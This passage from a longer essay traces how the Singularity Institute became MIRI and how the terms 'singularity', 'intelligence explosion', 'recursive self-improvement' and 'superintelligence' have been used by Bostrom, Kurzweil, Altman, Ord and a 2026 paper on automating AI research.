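The sale pleased at least one donor, who had found it bizarre that the Institute gave stage time to speakers who did not agree with it. This donor expected to give more now that the Institute had sold the conference.

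### Did the Institute change its name for credibility?

According to the common account, the Institute changed its name to look more credible, by putting Good's idea ahead of Kurzweil's. To test this, it helps to ask separately why the Institute gave up its old name, why it did so at that time, and why it chose the new one.

The sale explains the timing of the name change. In June 2012 the Institute did not expect to change its name for at least a year, but within six months it had promised to do so. The deal with Singularity University is the only known event in between that could have forced the decision. The university also had reason to want the change, because it was acquiring Singularity brands and would not have wanted another organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area to keep using one.

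Concern for credibility could have made the Institute willing to sell, even if it did not start the negotiations. As the earlier complaints show, people there already suspected that the word "Singularity" was putting off the researchers they most wanted to reach. One commenter on Fox's post joked that the two organisations had "successfully applied the coase theorem", after the economist Ronald Coase, which holds that if two parties can bargain easily, a piece of property will end up with whichever of them values it more, no matter who owns it at first. An institute that valued the name more than the university did would have refused to sell, while one that thought the name was doing it harm would have accepted almost any offer. We can't tell how large a part this concern played without knowing the price and how the two sides divided it between the conference and the name.

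The university approached the Institute in late 2011, about half a year before the Institute asked its supporters for new names. According to that request, the idea had come from somebody other than its author. It may have come from a colleague who was tired of explaining the difference from Kurzweil, or it may have come up in the talks with the university. If it came up in the talks, the request is weaker evidence that the Institute wanted a new name for reasons of its own. But the reasons given were all about reputation, with no mention of any talks, so the colleague seems the more likely source.

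Muehlhauser came closest to publicly confirming the common account on the day of the sale. He said in the university's press release that the meaning of "Singularity" had "broadened" since 2000, when the founders set up the Institute to study self-improving AI. He did not name Kurzweil, whose organisation was paying him, or call the broader meaning disreputable. When Fox later argued that Singularity University had little to do with the Singularity even in Kurzweil's sense, Muehlhauser replied that he expected the university to disagree, because Kurzweil's Singularity was about accelerating technological change and the university helped people contribute to that change. He was therefore willing to accept that the word now fitted the university.

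The Institute's stated wish to avoid "brand confusion" also overlaps with a concern for credibility. Some academics thought poorly of Singularity University, so the Institute's standing with them would have improved once they stopped confusing the two. The businessman with a product to sell would only have learned which organisation to e-mail. The Institute could honestly give confusion as its reason without admitting that some of the confusion was embarrassing.

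The Institute did little in public to distance itself from Kurzweil. It agreed to keep helping with the Summit under its new owner, and praised the university's commitment to quality. Its January newsletter promoted a documentary called "The Singularity", listing Kurzweil first among the people interviewed. The praise may partly have been politeness towards a buyer, but an organisation that mainly wanted to escape the association would probably not have promised to keep producing a conference with that buyer.

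The turn to research is a weaker explanation for dropping "Singularity" from the name, although later accounts often connect the two. For example, Open Philanthropy, which became one of MIRI's largest donors, reports the 2013 name change and the shift in main focus to technical research in the same sentence. The two changes happened at about the same time, and selling the conference helped with both. But the Institute said it had published more peer-reviewed work in 2012 than in all its earlier years together, so the old name had not kept it from doing research. The shift better explains why the new name includes "Research".

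Credibility did matter in the choice of the new name, since the Institute asked researchers what they would be comfortable with and took their advice. But that advice counts against the other half of the common account, that the Institute replaced Kurzweil's word with Good's. A name built on the intelligence explosion would have been the kind that the researchers found partisan. The new name dropped Kurzweil's word but contains neither Good's name nor his phrase, although a few months earlier the Institute had suggested calling itself the I.J. Good Institute.

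The Institute did put Good's phrase in the title of Muehlhauser's popular book. On 6 December it still planned to publish an e-book called *Facing the Singularity*, and on 9 January it thanked a volunteer for translating the text into French under that title. The book came out on 1 February as *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, so the Institute must have settled on the new title in the same few weeks that it announced its new name. A sale of the "Singularity Institute" brand would not obviously have covered a book title, and the staff could have chosen a title as neutral as "MIRI". Their choice of Good's phrase is therefore better evidence than the organisation's name that they preferred his term to "singularity".

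## Use of the two terms since 2013

About a year and a half after the Institute put Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" on the cover of Muehlhauser's book, Bostrom also chose it over "singularity" in *Superintelligence* (2014), which had a much larger audience. His opening chapter begins with the history of economic growth, but he warns on its first page that the book is not about "exponential growth" or "the miscellaneous notions sometimes gathered under the rubric of 'the singularity.'"

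A few pages later, Bostrom explains why he avoids the word "singularity". Writers have used it "confusedly in many disparate senses", and it has acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these senses and connotations are irrelevant to his argument, so he expects to "gain clarity" from more precise terms. He wants to keep one idea, "the possibility of an intelligence explosion, particularly the prospect of machine superintelligence". He then quotes Good's 1965 argument.

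Bostrom presents the decision as a matter of clarity, but he also calls the word's aura "unholy", which suggests that he was worried about its reputation too. The Institute had made both complaints in 2012. Bostrom was one of its advisers, but he had known that the word was ambiguous since at least 1998, when he pointed out three uses of it.

Like Muehlhauser and Salamon, Bostrom avoids basing his case on growth curves. He mentions Hanson's extrapolation from past jumps in economic growth, which implies that the world economy would double about every two weeks after another jump of similar size. But he says he does not "place much weight" on this pattern, so distrust of such extrapolations is not enough reason to reject the rest of his argument.

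Other writers about the future had the same doubts about the word. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, the novelist Ramez Naam objects that a singularity in mathematics involves infinity, whereas a machine twice as intelligent as a human can't necessarily make itself infinitely intelligent. He also dislikes people offering the Singularity as an answer to poverty, illness and climate change. The journalist George Dvorsky agrees to retire the word and prefers "Intelligence Explosion". But he then describes the danger as an "exploding population" of specialised systems, some of which might improve themselves. Dvorsky was therefore already using the phrase in a different sense from Good, whose machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity.

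Among AI safety researchers, the word "singularity" seems to have declined. AISafety.info, a project that writes introductions to the subject, says in an answer on the Effective Altruism Forum that the term is "no longer in much use by the AI alignment community". The project's writers should know how that community talks, but they give no figures. Counts from comparable texts would be better evidence, but they could mislead, because "singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics and physics, and a search for "superintelligence" would find every text that cites Bostrom's book.

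The decline is not complete even there. The LessWrong wiki still has an entry on the Singularity, which explains Yudkowsky's three schools and says that the site mostly uses the term to mean the intelligence explosion. A shorter version of the entry mentions the point at which self-improving AI becomes far more intelligent than humans and the future becomes unpredictable, which combines two of the schools Yudkowsky had separated.

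### "Singularity" outside the field

Kurzweil kept the word "singularity" in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the sequel to his 2005 book. According to Penguin's summary, he expects AI to exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and to become "superintelligent" in the 2030s. He also expects that by 2045 people will connect their brains directly to AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold, which the summary calls "the Singularity." The Publishers Weekly review quotes him as expecting "superhuman AI" to help engineers build these connections.

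Kurzweil's use of "singularity" still mainly has the accelerating-change meaning, because his forecast depends on predicted dates for technological progress, but the event he describes is a merger of people and machines. The Singularity Institute's founders had used the word in 2000 for the creation of the first smarter-than-human mind. Kurzweil's schedule puts that around 2030, so people who accept all his dates could still disagree by fifteen years about when the singularity happens. A reviewer for the Cato Institute changes the meaning again by putting AI that can redesign both itself and us at the core of Kurzweil's definition. That is close to Yudkowsky's broad version of the intelligence explosion, which includes enhanced people.

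Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, mixes the meanings more thoroughly. His June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He then predicts what AI will do in 2026 and 2027 and what life will be like in the 2030s, predictions that the strong event-horizon claim rules out. Near the end, he says we are climbing a "long arc of exponential technological progress" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve".

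That last description is of accelerating change, which conflicts with his opening. An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so no year stands out as a takeoff or a horizon. If capability doubles every year, each year adds as much as all the years before it. Altman also suggests that AI might let researchers do ten years' work in one. A doubling that used to take a year would then take about five weeks, and the curve would bend sharply upwards.

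The essay also contains a little of Good's argument. Altman calls using AI tools to build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he admits that this differs from an AI rewriting its own code without help. Fortune (2025) noted this qualification, explaining that he meant researchers using AI, not fully automated improvement. Overall, Altman's singularity is a trend like Kurzweil's, described with some of Vinge's imagery, and the word "Gentle" in his title implies that it will not be an explosion.

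The choice of word can also depend on the audience. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the phrase "a singularity story" in the title of his newsletter, *Import AI 458*. In the text, he wrote that an AI able to develop its own successor would start "a process of recursive self-improvement" (Clark, 2026). Four months later he co-wrote a policy paper that called the danger an intelligence explosion.

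### What "intelligence explosion" means in 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 28 September 2026. Its twenty-two authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that compresses years of advances into months or less, and does not call it a singularity.

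Chan and colleagues cite Good in their first sentence, and their mechanism resembles his. AI systems take over more of the research that produces AI, so each generation adds to the workforce that builds the next. But Good's argument starts from a machine far better than anyone at everything, while theirs starts from AI that matches experts at AI research. They note that even superhuman systems might be poor at some tasks, such as handling objects. Good was also describing how capable the machines would become, whereas the new definition is about how fast research goes.

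Much of the expected acceleration comes from the number of AI researchers that could be run. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. Models used about 500,000 tokens each on research tasks of up to eight hours, which implies a workforce of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues widen this to a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies now employ only thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than present systems.

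In one version of their model, every improvement reduces the computing power needed to run AI, so the same computers can run more automated researchers, who find further improvements. Progress accelerates even though no researcher becomes more intelligent. In the other version, AI does become more capable, but the model converts the gain into an equivalent number of extra researchers. The authors call this conversion "potentially questionable" and point out that a huge number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius.

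The philosopher Toby Ord had objected to models of the first kind a month earlier, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He says that they describe an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", and that nobody using them has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence. He accepts them as a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent and presumably would if that helped. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in 2013, when he classed Hanson's economy of copied brains as a mere speedup. The case in the 2026 paper is closer to an explosion than Hanson's, since the AIs keep improving the software they run on, but in both cases the gain is in the number of minds.

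Chan and colleagues use the phrase only when AI itself drives the speed-up in AI research. Progress might also accelerate if governments tripled research budgets, but that would not count. Nor does their definition require Good's machine. It doesn't settle which advances to count. They want governments to detect the onset of an intelligence explosion. Anyone drafting a reporting rule would first need a precise definition, but Chan and colleagues concede in a note that defining an intelligence explosion precisely "is tricky and remains an area for future work".

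Other writers use the phrase even more broadly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI that can replace human researchers compressing decades of "scientific, technological and intellectual development" into years or months. That development includes medicine and materials as well as AI, so this use of the phrase overlaps with the general speedup that Yudkowsky had told readers not to confuse with an intelligence explosion.

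These differences matter in practice because a government that hears only "intelligence explosion" can't tell which kind to prepare for. Forethought expects an explosion in software alone to begin in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. If the feedback also needs better chips, countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands share in it. If it needs the whole industrial base, China and the Gulf states are more likely to be involved.

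The uses differ in whether they cover the following hypothetical case. AI researchers, each only as good as the best human researcher, spend three months making AI cheaper to run. They make as much progress as people would have made in three years, but the AI is no more intelligent at the end than at the start.

| Term and author | Does the case count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion, Good | No | Nobody has built a more intelligent machine |
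| Intelligence explosion, Ord | No | It is an efficiency explosion |
| Intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues | Yes | AI has compressed years of AI progress into months |
| Recursive self-improvement, Ord | Yes | AI has helped to improve AI |

### "Recursive self-improvement" and "superintelligence"

Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole process by which AI helps build better AI. He includes cases where people still do nearly all the work, where the AI builds a new system instead of changing itself, and where the gains soon taper off. On this definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, but whether it will lead to an intelligence explosion is still an open question.

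He also restricts "singularity" to its mathematical sense, after remarking that futurists use it "often with an almost mystical undertone". Hyperbolic growth has a singularity in this sense and exponential growth does not, but some growth is faster than exponential and still has no singularity. If the capability of AI, A, grows at the rate A × log A, then it is squared over each interval of a fixed length, for example from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. A eventually overtakes every exponential, yet it is finite on every date.

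An intelligence explosion therefore doesn't have to be a singularity, although Muehlhauser and Salamon had introduced both terms for the same chain of events. Ord adds that no singularity can occur if each generation of AI takes a fixed time to build the next. Only a finite number of generations can then be built before any given date, however large the gains are.

Journalists tend to treat the terms as interchangeable. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026), an Axios report on the September paper, describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems improving themselves "rapidly" and refers to the paper's "RSI scenarios". In the paper itself, the term appears only in the reference list, in the titles of two works, one of which Clark co-wrote. A Chinese headline, *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (董), also uses the abbreviation, calling the work the first "RSI paper"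 by Hinton, the "godfather of AI". Under Ord's definition an RSI scenario could be slow and harmless, but readers of the Axios report would expect a sudden acceleration.

"Superintelligence" names a result without implying how AI gets there, which may help explain its appeal to people who disagree about self-improvement. Altman calls OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" in the same essay that forecasts a smooth exponential. But some writers use this word loosely too. Quillette (2024) listed "singularity", "strong AI" and "artificial general intelligence" as other names for superintelligence, although artificial general intelligence usually means AI at about the human level. Chan and colleagues mostly write "superhuman", but the summary that accompanies their paper, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, uses "superintelligent".

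MIRI's leaders have also come to emphasize the result, superhuman AI, over the process that might produce it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The American subtitle refers to "Superhuman AI" and the British one to "Superintelligent AI", and neither refers to an explosion. This wording fits a change in Yudkowsky's expectations. According to AISafety.info, he now thinks that ordinary improvements by human engineers may produce large leaps in capability before recursive self-improvement begins. If he is right, AI could become dangerous without Good's feedback loop, and a name for the loop would direct attention to the wrong stage.

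"Intelligence explosion" also works badly as a name for an event or a period, because it describes a process. Soares has said he still uses "singularity" for the arrival of superintelligence and "post-singularity" for the time after it.

### Why the phrase spread

Anyone could have taken "intelligence explosion" directly from Good, and several authors evidently did. Chan and colleagues cite Good and a 1951 text by Alan Turing, but nothing by Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser or Bostrom. Ord quotes Good for "intelligence explosion" but credits Yudkowsky, in 2001, with "recursive self-improvement". On this evidence, the Institute has a better claim to have spread "recursive self-improvement", its own name for the mechanism, than "intelligence explosion", which it adopted in place of "singularity". Citations are an imperfect guide, though, because scholars often cite the original source of an idea rather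 than the person who told them about it.

Bostrom's book probably reached more of these authors than the Institute's papers did. Miles Brundage wrote in his review that the long-term risks of AI had until then mostly been discussed in conference papers, journalistic books and wide-ranging edited volumes. One of his examples was *Singularity Hypotheses*, the collection that contained the Institute's 2012 chapters. Quillette credits Bostrom's book, more than any other, with moving concerns about AI safety from "silly" to "serious".

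It is hard to say how much credit the Institute deserves for the book's influence. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, traces his interest to his time among the transhumanists two decades earlier, before the Institute existed. So he had encountered both the idea and the confusion over "singularity" independently. But he had advised the Institute for ten years by the time the book came out, and ideas could have passed in either direction. Chalmers had also presented Good's argument to academic philosophers in 2010, though he kept the word "singularity".

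Events in AI research are another cause, and they best explain the attention the phrase received in 2026. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1 per cent in March. According to the 董 report, Hinton wrote on 3 October that the idea of an explosion through recursive self-improvement is old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon. The Institute's change of vocabulary more than thirteen years earlier can't explain why those researchers took up the subject when they did, though it may have helped to keep Good's phrase in use until then.
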